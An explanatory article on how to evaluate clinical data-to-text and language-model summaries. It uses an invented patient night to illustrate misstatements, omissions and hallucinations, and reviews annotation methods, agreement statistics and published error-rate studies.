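# Evaluating data-to-text systems in healthcare: accuracy, omissions and misstated clinical facts

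## What do these systems do, and where can facts go wrong?

Data-to-text systems automatically turn data such as sensor readings, tables of measurements or coded records into prose. Weather forecasting has been one of their most successful uses, where a program turns a small table of predicted winds and temperatures into the paragraph a forecaster would otherwise have to write. In healthcare, the data describe a patient, and the reader is someone who may act on the text, often a nurse starting a shift or a doctor who has not met the patient.

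The inputs are very different kinds of data. A bedside monitor can store heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation (the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen) every second. Laboratories return tables of dated results. The chart, which is the patient's whole electronic record, contains these along with drug orders, doses given, allergies and years of notes typed by staff.

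The outputs range from a few lines to several pages. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes hospitals in Taiwan where a language model drafts each section of the nursing handover and the nurse revises and confirms it. A discharge summary has to cover much more. A premature baby may stay in intensive care for months, and *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* lists vital signs, laboratory results, medications, procedures and screening tests among the records that accumulate daily. The review by Han, Beyan and colleagues (2026), *Large language models in medical time series analysis*, also covers reports on electrocardiograms and health assessments from wearable sensors. Consultation notes are a related case, but their input, a conversation between doctor and patient, is already language.

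### An invented night on the ward

In this invented example, a data-to-text system receives the record of one patient's night in hospital and produces this text: "The patient had one brief desaturation and oxygen was raised to 4 L/min. Potassium was 5.6 at 06:00. Creatinine is rising. Gentamicin was given at 23:10." The record contains eight facts, where a fact is one checkable item of information. It includes two potassium samples, the later one from 06:00.

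| Fact in the record | Generated text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium 4.8, then 5.9 mmol/L | 5.6 at 06:00 | Misstated |
| Creatinine 118, then 164 µmol/L | Rising | Conveyed |
| Oxygen saturation below 88% from 02:10 to 02:45 | One brief desaturation | Misstated |
| Oxygen raised from 2 to 4 L/min | Raised to 4 L/min | Conveyed |
| Temperature 38.6 °C at 04:00 | Nothing | Absent |
| Gentamicin ordered 23:10, cancelled 23:40, never given | Given at 23:10 | Misstated |
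| Enoxaparin 40 mg given at 20:00 | Nothing | Absent |
| Anaphylaxis to penicillin | Nothing | Absent |

The record is the source, meaning the data that the system received and the standard for checking its text. The text contains five claims, or checkable statements, two of them in the first sentence. The claims about oxygen flow and creatinine are right. The other three are misstatements, which means that the source contradicts them. Few clinicians would call 35 minutes "brief", though they might disagree about the exact limit. The potassium error is harder to spot because 5.6 and 5.9 are both somewhat high, so either would be plausible. The gentamicin claim could do harm because it suggests a false explanation for the creatinine result. Gentamicin is an antibiotic that can injure the kidneys, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail to clear it, so a doctor who reads the last two sentences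 together may blame the drug.

The text leaves out three facts altogether. An omission is a clinically important fact in the source that the text does not convey, and there is a good case that each of these qualifies. The patient has a fever. The penicillin allergy matters if anyone considers treating that fever with antibiotics. Enoxaparin, which prevents blood clots, leaves the body largely through the kidneys, so its dose needs to be reviewed when creatinine rises. Overall, two of the text's five claims are correct, and it conveys two of the eight facts in the source.

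The text contains no hallucination in the strict sense of a claim with no basis in the source. "The chest X-ray was clear" would be one, because the record mentions no X-ray. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, which describes ChatEHR, a system at Stanford that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart. Their term for a misstatement is "inaccuracy", and their example is a laboratory value given as 5.0 when the record has 3.5. Many other researchers call both kinds of error hallucinations and would count the gentamicin sentence as one.

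### The pipeline

Before language models, the standard design was a chain of separate modules. *An Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems* (Reiter, 2007) describes four: signal analysis, data interpretation, document planning (choosing and ordering content), and microplanning and realisation (choosing words and building grammatical sentences). The BabyTalk project, at the universities of Aberdeen and Edinburgh, applied this design to data about babies in neonatal intensive care.

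Its first system, BT-45, wrote several paragraphs from about 45 minutes of second-by-second readings and records of events such as drug doses and changes to equipment settings. According to *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* (2009), staff made decisions of similar quality with BT-45's texts and with graphs, but made better decisions with texts written by human experts. *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation* (2008), by Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, examined BT-45's texts for faults. It printed one of the poorer texts next to the data behind it, so readers can trace individual facts from the data to the text.

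The first stage is signal analysis, in which algorithms search each channel for spikes, dips and trends, and mark implausible readings as artefacts (sensor faults rather than events in the baby). Anything they miss is unavailable to later modules. BT-45 was poor at detecting patterns that lasted minutes rather than seconds, which particularly hurt its accounts of temperature, because temperature changes slowly. A detector with the same weakness might pick up only the first sharp dip in the invented patient's 35 minutes, and the generated text would then report "one brief desaturation".

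Data interpretation applies medical knowledge to group and label what the algorithms found. In the published example, staff tried three times to place a line in a baby's vein, at 13:53, 13:58 and 14:08, and removed it each time. BT-45 merged these entries into a single failed insertion from 13:53 to 14:09, and the text reported "3 failed attempts to insert a peripheral venous line at 13:53". That is tolerable, but if the third attempt had worked, BT-45 would have dated the success to 13:53 as well, 15 minutes too early. The error would come from the handover between modules, where the start of the merged event becomes the time in the text, even though the grouping and the sentence are both sensible.

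Most omissions arise in document planning, and most of them are intended. BT-45 scored events for medical importance and dropped those with low scores. In the example, its text described blood oxygen falling to 8.1 and then, two sentences later, falling to 9.3. In between, the sensor had shown a rise to about 19. BT-45 correctly classed this as an artefact, and left it out. The figures were all correct, but staff complained that the passage made no sense. The low score for artefacts also had a worse effect. Clinical experts had decided in advance that the right response to this episode was to adjust the monitoring equipment, but BT-45's text, unlike the human-written summary, did not mention sensor faults.

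The facts a text should include also depend on its reader. Gatt, Portet and colleagues (2009) point out that parents, and staff in different roles, need different information about the same baby.

*BT-Nurse* (Hunter, Freer and colleagues, 2011) used the design on the ward at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh to summarise twelve-hour nursing shifts from the live patient database. Real records needed two more steps at the start of the chain. One translated database entries and typed phrases into standard events, so that "bolus of sodium chloride infusing" became the administration of a named drug by infusion. The other filled in missing data. For example, if nobody had entered the time at which a baby received a breathing tube, the software estimated it from the hourly ventilator observations. Such an estimate may be good, but no member of staff recorded it, and if it is wrong, the summary can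 still present it as an observation.

Nurses who read BT-Nurse summaries of babies in their own care found both incorrect facts and omissions. The software sometimes listed problems as current after staff had resolved them, because it misread a database table. The invented gentamicin dose could arise in a similar way if a program treated the table of orders as a table of doses given. BT-Nurse also had a fixed rule of leaving out the size of the breathing tube, which is usually of little interest. One nurse objected that the summary should have mentioned a size 2.0 tube because the baby was very small. Hunter and colleagues attributed most of the 46 remarks about incorrect content to bugs, and some to errors in the record itself. *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care*, a longer paper on the system from 2012, adds that data the hospital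 kept mainly for display to staff were difficult to process.

A pipeline is clumsy, but it carries a laboratory value from database to sentence as a stored number, so there is little opportunity for 5.9 to turn into 5.6. When an error does appear, an engineer can inspect what each module passed to the next and find the module responsible.

### Giving the record to a language model

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. Given a record and an instruction, together called a prompt, it interprets the data, selects what to report and writes the summary in one pass, usually without a list of chosen events for an engineer to check. Its prose is far smoother than BT-45's, but it generates a potassium value the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that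 process forces the digits to match the record.

The readings must still be put into a form the model accepts. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared three forms in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, using a public dataset from the homes of 56 people with dementia. The first was the raw readings written out as text. The second was a short set of statistics for each measurement (mean, minimum, maximum and spread), with flags for abnormal values. The third was a set of plots with the normal limits drawn in, for a model that accepts images.

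Their two worked cases show how summaries can misstate patient data. On one day a patient's systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading, reached 177 mmHg against an upper limit of 140, but the summary described blood pressure as within normal limits. On another day the pressure peaked at 188 at 14:36 and was still high at 17:55. The summary reported high pressure but gave the peak as 150 and the time as 13:00 to 13:30. These errors occurred even though the prompts told the models to report only what the data supported.

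The form of the input seems to affect how many abnormal findings a model mentions. Four open models mentioned at most 2.1% of them when given raw readings, and between 18.8% and 36.7% when given statistics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given plots, mentioned 45.7%. However, Gemini is a stronger model, and the prompts also differed. Only the statistics and plot prompts included normal ranges and asked for phrases such as "Abnormally High", the kind of wording the scoring required. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

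Statistics help a model with long runs of numbers, and they also destroy information before it writes a word. *Integrating Text and Time-Series into (Large) Language Models to Predict Medical Outcomes* (2025) is about forecasting deaths in hospital and not about summaries, but its preparation of the data is a clear instance: 48 hours of readings become six averages per measurement, or one for about every eight hours. Suppose the invented patient's saturation sat at 85% for the 35 minutes and at 96% for the rest of an eight-hour block. The average is

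(35 × 85 + 445 × 96) / 480 ≈ 95.2%,

which looks entirely healthy. No model, however capable, could recover the desaturation from that figure. A minimum would preserve the depth of the dip and lose its length.

Whole charts pose a different problem because of their size. In ChatEHR, the clinician first chooses which types of data to load and from what dates. Only about a third of sessions used every available type. The software then assembles that part of the record and passes it to a model. If the material exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, the software splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. A fact can be lost at each of these steps. An allergy that a clinic noted years ago may fall outside the chosen dates. A split could put the gentamicin order in one chunk and its cancellation in another, and the first chunk alone would suggest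 that treatment went ahead. The data types that Shah and colleagues list include medication orders, but an order alone is not evidence that anyone gave the drug.

Most of the errors found in a manual review of ChatEHR's summaries were of four kinds: events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values or vital signs, actions credited to the wrong person, and mistaken inferences about the overall plan, such as taking tests of the lungs for tests of the heart. The BabyTalk engineers would recognize the first two, at least in outline. They would find the last less familiar, because BT-45 and BT-Nurse could draw only the inferences written into their rules.

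Stanford also piloted a system that, much like BT-Nurse, drafted shift summaries for nurses from routine bedside observations, medications and measurements. One draft in eight was usable, and the team concluded that both the prompt and the selection of data needed substantial work.

That selection also affects what counts as an error. If a clinician loads only the past month of a chart and the penicillin reaction dates from years before, the model's text can match its source completely and still leave the next doctor unaware of the allergy. Strictly, this is not an omission, because the source never included the reaction. Mistakes in the record can also make a true statement count as an error. If a nurse had given the gentamicin at 23:10, before the cancellation, and forgotten to chart the dose, the sentence about it would be true but still count as a misstatement.

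## What counts as an error in a clinical summary?

A system's error rate depends on what its checkers count as an error. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, estimated that medical reports that support clinical decisions would need fewer than one error per thousand texts. They examined 21 basketball reports that neural networks had written from match statistics and found 418 errors, or about 20 per report. Three readers sorted these errors into six categories, which medical researchers have since adapted.

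Wrong numbers were the largest group, with 184 errors, followed by wrong names, with 105. The name category covers people, places, organisations and days of the week, and in a clinical summary it would also have to cover drugs. Another 80 were word errors, meaning any other incorrect word. There were 19 context errors, in which a phrase leads readers to a false inference because of the surrounding text. For example, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" came straight after a sentence about a team's leading scorer, although Thomas played for the opposing side. Six statements were not checkable, either because the information did not exist or because finding it would take too long. Three errors were classed as "other", a last resort, and the remaining 21 had no majority category.

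The invented patient's record can illustrate five of the six:

| Category | Generated text | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Potassium was 5.6 at 06:00 | 5.9 |
| Name | Dalteparin was given at 20:00 | Enoxaparin |
| Word | Creatinine is falling | A rise from 118 to 164 |
| Context | After enoxaparin, the patient developed a fever | Both events, in that order, with nothing to link them |
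| Not checkable | The patient was anxious about going home | Nothing about mood |

These categories describe which part of the sentence is wrong, which may help an engineer find the cause, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous the error is. A potassium of 5.9 reported as 5.6 is a number error, and so is one reported as 3.9, which would look normal. Omissions have no category. Word errors were also the hardest of the common kinds to agree on. All three readers gave the same verdict on only 29 of the 80 wrong words, compared with 124 of the 184 wrong numbers. In a clinical summary, mistakes with "left", "given" or "no" would all be word errors.

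Even the number of errors can be ambiguous. Suppose a patient received enoxaparin 40 mg at 20:00 and paracetamol 1 g at 22:00, and the summary contains the sentence "Paracetamol 40 mg was given at 20:00". Either the drug is wrong, which is one error, or the dose and the time are wrong, which is two. Thomson and Reiter told their annotators to choose the interpretation with the fewest mistakes. That rule gives a count of one, but a nurse who reads the sentence may still conclude that the patient missed the enoxaparin.

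*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the scheme to medicine, using summaries written for patients from a doctor's account of their hospital stay. Nine of its eleven labels cover unsupported content (conditions, procedures, medications, times, locations, numbers, names, words and other), one covers contradicted facts, and one covers medically incorrect statements. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses the same scheme.

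The error labels overlap. In the guidelines, "no blood clots in your leg" is an example of an unsupported condition, even though it contradicts the patient's scan, which had shown a clot. Annotators who were unsure had to use whichever label came first in the list, and "contradicted fact" came tenth. The two annotators applied that label to only 15 of 286 errors in doctor-written summaries, which probably undercounts misstatements.

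### Errors that matter more in medicine

Some of the most dangerous errors in a clinical summary are negation errors, such as dropping the "no" from "no history of diabetes". *CuraView* (2026), a system for detecting errors in discharge summaries, gives them a separate category. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 12,999 sentences that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. They found hallucinations, which they defined to include misstatements, in 191 sentences, and 56 of these were negations. The team, from the note-writing company Tortus AI, considered negations the most worrying type. Many were in the plan, and a reader who was not at the consultation cannot tell whether a statement has been reversed.

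Laterality (left or right) is a similar case. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, studied German reports of thrombectomies, operations in which a doctor removes a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. Four small models each summarized the detailed findings sections of reports on the same 100 operations, and two radiologists assessed the 400 summaries. Of these, 96 contained what the researchers called hallucinations, most of them misstatements in the sense used here. Naming the wrong side was the most common kind, with 51 cases, and naming the wrong vessel accounted for another 35. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and were compressed to save memory, so the rate can't be generalized to larger ones.

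One of the operations had caused a bleed that stopped by itself. All the models' summaries omitted the bleed and stated that there had been no complication. This false statement leaves the reader uninformed, as an omission would, and also gives them a reason not to look for complications.

Timing errors are hard to spot because the rest of the claim can be right. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) lists the sentence "The patient's most recent pulse was 95 bpm" as an error because the reading was not the most recent. Data-to-text systems are particularly prone to this error because their sources hold many values of the same measurement. A summary that gave the invented patient's latest potassium as 4.8 would contain a real result from the record but hide the dangerous one. Timing errors also affect drugs. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes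 timelines that a language model built from 52 mental health notes. Human reviewers found 608 timing errors in them. In 151 cases, the model gave the admission date for a drug the patient was already taking before admission. A doctor could then mistake a long-standing treatment for a new one.

*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of timing error. When a patient with a suspected heart attack needs transfer to a hospital that can reopen the blocked artery, doctors at the two hospitals discuss the case by phone. GPT-4o summarised transcripts of 31 such calls, and trainee doctors compared the summaries with the audio. Two summaries had events in the wrong order. Seven contained times that nobody had mentioned, though the prompt had partly encouraged this by asking for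 the number of minutes since the chest pain began.

The same doctors found a more harmful error. Several times, GPT-4o listed a drug as given when the caller had said it was under consideration or ready to give. The next doctor might then withhold a dose that the patient still needs. The invented gentamicin dose, which someone ordered and then cancelled, is the equivalent error in structured data. Wrenn and colleagues point out that readers can check a comment on vital signs if the summary also includes the figures, but have nothing to check a claimed dose against.

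A summary can also state a diagnosis more firmly than the doctor did, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of notes written from consultations, tells reviewers to flag any note that presupposes a diagnosis the doctor was still evaluating. This error fits awkwardly into Thomson and Reiter's scheme, because the summary names the right disease and only leaves out "possible".

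### Absent from the data, or false of the patient?

Thomson and Reiter had readers mark false statements, using any source to check them. A sentence that correctly named a sports team's next opponent was therefore accepted, even though the system had received no fixture list. By the same standard, "The chest X-ray was clear" would not be an error in a clinical summary if the patient had a clear X-ray that morning, even if the system's source contained nothing about it.

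Thomson and Reiter chose to judge statements against real-world facts rather than the input data because they thought this was closer to what users want. It also allows sensible guesses that turn out to be true. A home game of the Memphis Grizzlies is nearly always in Memphis, but a rule based on the input data would mark "in Memphis" as wrong if the data did not include the venue. Readers who know the sport can also check a text faster if they do not have to learn what data each system received. Thomson and Reiter acknowledged that others disagree.

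*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that people should specify the "reference world" they are checking against before they call something a hallucination. That world is easy to consult for a basketball game, where anyone can look up the score, but often not for a hospital ward. If nobody charted whether a patient was confused at three in the morning, a checker has no record to compare with the summary.

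The stronger argument for judging a summary against its source is that a system can be right by luck. Suppose one patient in ten has a drug allergy, and a system writes "No known drug allergies" whenever its source has no entry on the subject. The sentence is true for nine patients in ten, but it is a hallucination every time because the source doesn't support it. A hospital choosing a system needs errors counted against the source, because the system can't identify the patients for whom the sentence is false.

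Hegselmann and colleagues treated the source as the only truth about the patient because they could not expect annotators to read every note and table in the chart. When they applied this rule to 100 summaries written by doctors, the annotators marked 286 hallucinations. The researchers warn that these are usually not errors. The doctors knew things that were undocumented, were recorded elsewhere in the chart, or had changed just before the patient went home. The rule is fair to a machine that had only the source, but it unfairly penalizes doctors for using what else they knew about the patient.

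Evaluators who check a summary only against its source data will not count a charting mistake that the system copied faithfully as an error. That is the right check for whether the software works, but to find out whether the ward is safer, they also need to know what was true of the patients.

### When is an inference a fabrication?

Any rule that requires the source to support a summary's claims has to allow some inference. The invented patient's record doesn't state that creatinine is rising, but the claim follows from the increase from 118 to 164. Hegselmann and colleagues went further and accepted what any doctor could take for granted. If the notes mentioned a drug-eluting stent (a mesh tube that holds an artery open and releases medicine), the summary could say that the patient would receive two blood-thinning drugs, because this is routine. The summary could also say that "neurology"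 read a recording of brain activity, but it could name a specific department, such as the "Neuro Epilepsy Service", only if the notes did.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this boundary matters. In its experiment, a language model wrote a SOAP note from each of 100 conversations between doctors and patients. A SOAP note is a standard progress note with sections for the patient's account, the examination, the assessment and the plan. The researchers then used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess text that another system wrote. When they told the judge to flag every claim that the conversation did not explicitly support, the average rate of hallucination, including contradictions, was 35.2%. When they told it to accept synonyms and reasonable medical inferences, and gave it access to a database of medical terms, the rate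 for the same notes fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and has an interest in lower rates. Part of the fall is uncontroversial, though, because the literal judge had flagged "lisinopril" when the patient used the brand name Zestril, and "postprandial" when the patient said "after I eat". The two averages do not separate such synonyms from real inferences. A similar average also does not prove that the judge and the humans flagged the same claims.

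The conversation and note that the researchers print in full are a reason for caution. The patient has had burning stomach pain for three weeks and takes ibuprofen almost every day. The doctor orders tests, including one for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never gives a diagnosis for the pain. The note's assessment is "Peptic ulcer disease", with no "likely" or "possible", and the researchers accept this as valid inference. They accept "in no acute distress" because the vital signs were normal, although nobody in the conversation measures any. They also accept a plan to consider referral to a specialist, which the doctor never mentioned, because guidelines recommend it.

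The note's "15 pack-year history" should have failed even their own rules, which forbid quantities with no equivalent in the conversation. The patient smoked for about fifteen years, but a pack-year is one pack a day for one year, so the figure is right only if the patient smoked a pack a day. At half a pack a day, it would be 7.5 pack-years.

These inferences may be medically sound, but nothing in the wording separates them from what the doctor said, so a colleague who opens the chart next month will take them as a record of what the doctor concluded and planned. The heart-attack calls raise the same problem. One caller described a patient with cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and GPT-4o added a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by liver disease. The guess was reasonable, but the trainees marked it as a hallucination because nobody had made that diagnosis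 on the call. A receiving doctor who believes the diagnosis is established may not look for another cause. Wrenn and colleagues suggest scoring fabrications and valid inferences separately in future.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* offers a workable middle position. Its reviewers accept content that a clinician could reasonably infer from context, but they flag what the study calls "substantive over-reach", such as a presupposed diagnosis, or a duration or quantity that the patient did not give. Under that rule, reviewers would accept "lisinopril" and "postprandial" but flag the ulcer and the pack-years.

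Data-to-text systems have to make inferences, because their sources are mostly numbers that need interpreting, but they can make those inferences visible. For example, "Altered mental state in a patient with cirrhosis, possibly hepatic encephalopathy" gives the evidence and marks the diagnosis as a guess.

### When is leaving something out an omission?

Logic gives a tidy account of how a text can differ from its source. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, builds one on entailment: A entails B if B must be true whenever A is. For a source that contains only "potassium 5.9 at 06:00", the possibilities are these:

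| Relation | Generated text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | Potassium was 5.9 at 06:00 | Match |
| Only the source entails the text | Potassium was above 5.5 at 06:00 | Too weak |
| Only the text entails the source | Potassium was 5.9 at 06:00 and the chest X-ray was clear | Too strong |
| Neither entails the other, but both could be true | The chest X-ray was clear | Independent |
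| They cannot both be true | Potassium was 5.6 at 06:00 | Contradiction |

Under an entailment test, every useful summary of a patient's night is "too weak" because it deliberately leaves out most of the record. Van Deemter accepts that the test needs changing for summaries, which only have to keep the most important content. Entailment cannot identify that content, because importance depends on the reader and the purpose. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate which content is most important.

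Clinicians in the study by Asgari and colleagues reviewed 49,590 transcript sentences and counted one missing from the summary as an omission only if it was clinically relevant. They found 1,712 omissions, of which 286 could have changed the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. However, clinicians do not always agree on what is relevant. The trainees who rated the heart-attack calls often praised the summaries for filtering out unimportant talk, but also complained that laboratory tests, history and examination findings were missing. One trainee, who often gave lower scores than the others, commented mostly on missing details that might have changed treatment.

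Some omissions are worse than others because readers draw conclusions from them. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather forecast that does not mention a hurricane, which leads listeners to conclude that none is coming. Similarly, a doctor who reads a handover that does not mention allergies may conclude that the patient has none, but nobody would conclude that the patient had not eaten because the handover did not mention breakfast. There is therefore a strong reason to include any fact that readers would expect the summary to mention if it were true.

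A true statement can mislead in the same way. "Potassium was 4.8 in the first sample" is correct for the invented patient, but without the later 5.9 it suggests there is nothing to worry about. Van Deemter calls this a half truth. A checker who verified each claim separately would mark the statement correct.

### Facts that survive in part

There is a large middle ground between conveying a fact and omitting it. "Oxygen was raised to 4 L/min" leaves out the starting rate of 2 L/min, which few readers would miss. "Creatinine is rising" leaves out both values, so readers cannot tell how large the rise was. It was from 118 to 164, which suggests a kidney problem, but the same words would describe a rise from 118 to 121, which could be ordinary variation.

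A partial omission is a fact that the text conveys only in part, when the missing part is clinically important. In van Deemter's terms, the source entails the text but the text does not entail the source, and a clinician would need the missing information. By this definition, the creatinine sentence is a partial omission and the oxygen sentence is not. A lenient checker would still count two of the eight facts in the invented record as conveyed, while a strict one would count one as fully conveyed and another as partly conveyed.

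Many of the thrombectomy summaries probably omit a necessary fact, the side of the artery that the doctor reopened. Depending on the model, between 71 and 84 of the 100 summaries named the artery, but only 54 to 64 gave the side. At least 13 summaries from every model, and at least 21 from one, therefore named an artery without a side. A few of these may be legitimate, since the basilar artery runs up the midline and has no side. For the paired arteries, a checker who looks only for the vessel's name would give full marks to a summary that does not identify which half of the brain the clot was in.

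## How do people check a summary for errors?

Researchers mostly ask readers either to compare a summary with its source and mark each mistake, or to score qualities such as accuracy and usefulness, typically from 1 to 5. Marking mistakes takes much longer, but it produces a list of specific errors that other people can check, so it is the better standard for testing quicker methods, including software.

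### Marking errors step by step

Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators to mark errors in basketball reports through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each candidate first had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test report. Eighteen people took the test. Ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and one passed but took no further work. The other three, who all watched or played basketball regularly, marked all 21 reports.

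The annotators worked separately. They highlighted every wrong word or phrase, chose one of the six error categories for it, and wrote what the text should have said. If more than one set of corrections would work, they used the one with the fewest changes. Requiring a correction is useful because an annotator who only suspects that a number is wrong has to look it up.

For the invented patient, an annotator would change "5.6" to "5.9" and "brief" to "35-minute". The gentamicin sentence is harder to correct. Changing one word, "given" to "ordered", makes it true, but "Gentamicin was ordered at 23:10" would still lead many readers to assume that the patient received the drug. Annotators of clinical text therefore need a stricter rule that requires them to keep correcting a sentence until readers would correctly understand what happened.

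Thomson and Reiter then merged the three sets of marks. They ignored trivial differences, such as whether an annotator had highlighted "the" along with a team's name. They corrected marks that broke a written rule, such as a wrong weekday marked as a word error when the guidelines call it a name error. They settled the remaining disagreements by majority. They had also tried five annotators per report, which cost much more and changed little.

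The reports averaged 289 words, and the researchers needed 20 to 30 minutes to mark one themselves. Three annotators cost about $30 per report, including Amazon's fees, and each report also took half an hour of a researcher's time.

All three annotators marked 237 of the 418 errors and put them in the same category. Two annotators agreed on the category of another 160, and in 103 of those cases the third had marked nothing. Most of these 103 seemed to be real errors that the third annotator had missed, so even screened readers who know the subject overlook mistakes.

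When one of three readers misses an error, a majority vote corrects for it only if the other two notice the error. If only one does, the error isn't counted. That hardly matters for basketball summaries, but in a clinical summary the one reader who marks the error may be the only one who knows the drug.

### What an agreement figure means

Thomson and Reiter reported a kappa of 0.79 for the error categories. Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two doctors check the same 100 claims and each flags ten of them as wrong:

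| | Doctor B flags it | Doctor B accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Doctor A accepts it | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 claims out of 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who each flagged ten claims at random would agree on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible above chance:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

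Kappa measures agreement between reviewers after correcting for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. If two doctors checked the same 100 claims and each flagged ten different ones as errors, they would still agree on 80 claims, but kappa would be −0.11. Because errors in clinical summaries are usually rare, percentage agreement without this correction is a poor measure of whether reviewers find the same errors.

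Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce, and Fleiss' kappa, which Thomson and Reiter used, allows for more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and can take account of the distance between scores, so that 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than 1 and 5. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, an alpha below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

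Thomson and Reiter's agreement score of 0.79 is high, but they calculated it after correcting the marks that broke their rules. Agreement on the raw marks would have been lower.

### Who can check clinical text?

Thomson and Reiter thought that Mechanical Turk workers probably could not annotate medical text, and suggested hiring annotators instead. A lay reader can see that 5.6 is not 5.9, but would not know whether "altered mental state" supports a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy. Privacy is another obstacle, because a hospital cannot post its patients' records on a public marketplace.

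Researchers can recruit medically trained people online. *MedHalu* (2024), a study of false statements in answers to health questions, recruited 30 medical experts through Prolific, a site for research participants, at $18 an hour. Three experts judged each answer and highlighted the false parts, and the researchers kept work only from those who passed hidden attention checks. The researchers had used a language model to produce the false statements, and the experts' verdicts agreed very closely with the intended kinds of error, with an average kappa of 0.83. However, the experts had no patient record to search, and got through 50 answers in two hours. Checking a summary against a record is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

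Hegselmann and colleagues had two sixth-year medical students, both already working in a hospital, check 200 patient summaries for errors, 100 written by doctors and 100 by language models. The students practised on twelve examples, marked the summaries separately, and then discussed their marks until they agreed. Each student took 12 to 18 minutes per summary, even though the researchers had limited the sources to 4,000 characters, about a page and a half of text.

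The students ended up with 114 errors in the 100 generated summaries. Both had found 67 of them, one alone had found 13, and the other alone had found 34. A single student would therefore have missed either 11% or 30% of the errors. During the discussion, one student also withdrew about a third of his or her original marks in these summaries.

If each student had overlooked errors independently of the other, these figures suggest that both would have missed about 13 × 34 / 67, or 7, errors. The true number is probably higher, because an error subtle enough for one medical student to miss is more likely to be missed by another.

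Annotators can also agree on how many errors a summary contains but disagree about which they are. For the generated summaries, the students' error counts agreed well, with an alpha of 0.83, but the overlap between the words they had highlighted was only 0.44 on a scale where 1 means identical marks. Part of this gap arises because annotators can mark the same error differently. If "no history of diabetes" is wrong, one may highlight "no" and the other "diabetes". But even after the discussion had matched up such marks, both students had found only 59% of the errors.

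Data-to-text summaries in healthcare are harder to check than basketball reports or doctors' notes because annotators can't simply read the source data. A monitor that stores one reading per second produces 28,800 oxygen readings in eight hours. To check the phrase "one brief desaturation", an annotator needs a plot of the whole night or a program that finds every dip. If the system under test uses the same program, the annotator will miss the same dips the system missed.

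Annotators need a different procedure for omissions, because there are no words to highlight. They have to start from the source data and look for each important fact in the summary.

### Fifty doctors and 12,999 sentences

Asgari and colleagues had doctors check notes written by language models against the consultation transcripts, and the transcripts against the notes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the largest sentence-by-sentence annotation of such notes. The transcripts came from mock consultations between clinicians and actors playing patients.

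The researchers ran 18 experiments on 25 consultations each, changing the prompt or the sequence of steps between experiments. GPT-4 wrote nearly all the notes, but in one experiment clinicians wrote them for comparison. Fifty doctors checked the notes on CREOLA, an online platform the team had built. To join, they had to pass a questionnaire on the procedure, and they earned £5 per note.

For each sentence in a note, CREOLA highlighted the most similar sentences in the transcript, and a doctor decided whether they supported it. To find omissions, the doctor read the transcript and checked whether the note included the content of each clinically relevant sentence. Two doctors reviewed every note, and a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled their disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and minor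 otherwise.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two percentages in the second row are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. The omission rate also looks lower because transcripts contain greetings and small talk that no note should include. The averages per note, calculated from the published totals, are easier to interpret. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three quarters of all major errors.

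A rate of 1.47% amounts to about one major hallucination for every five notes, far above Thomson and Reiter's limit of one error per thousand texts.

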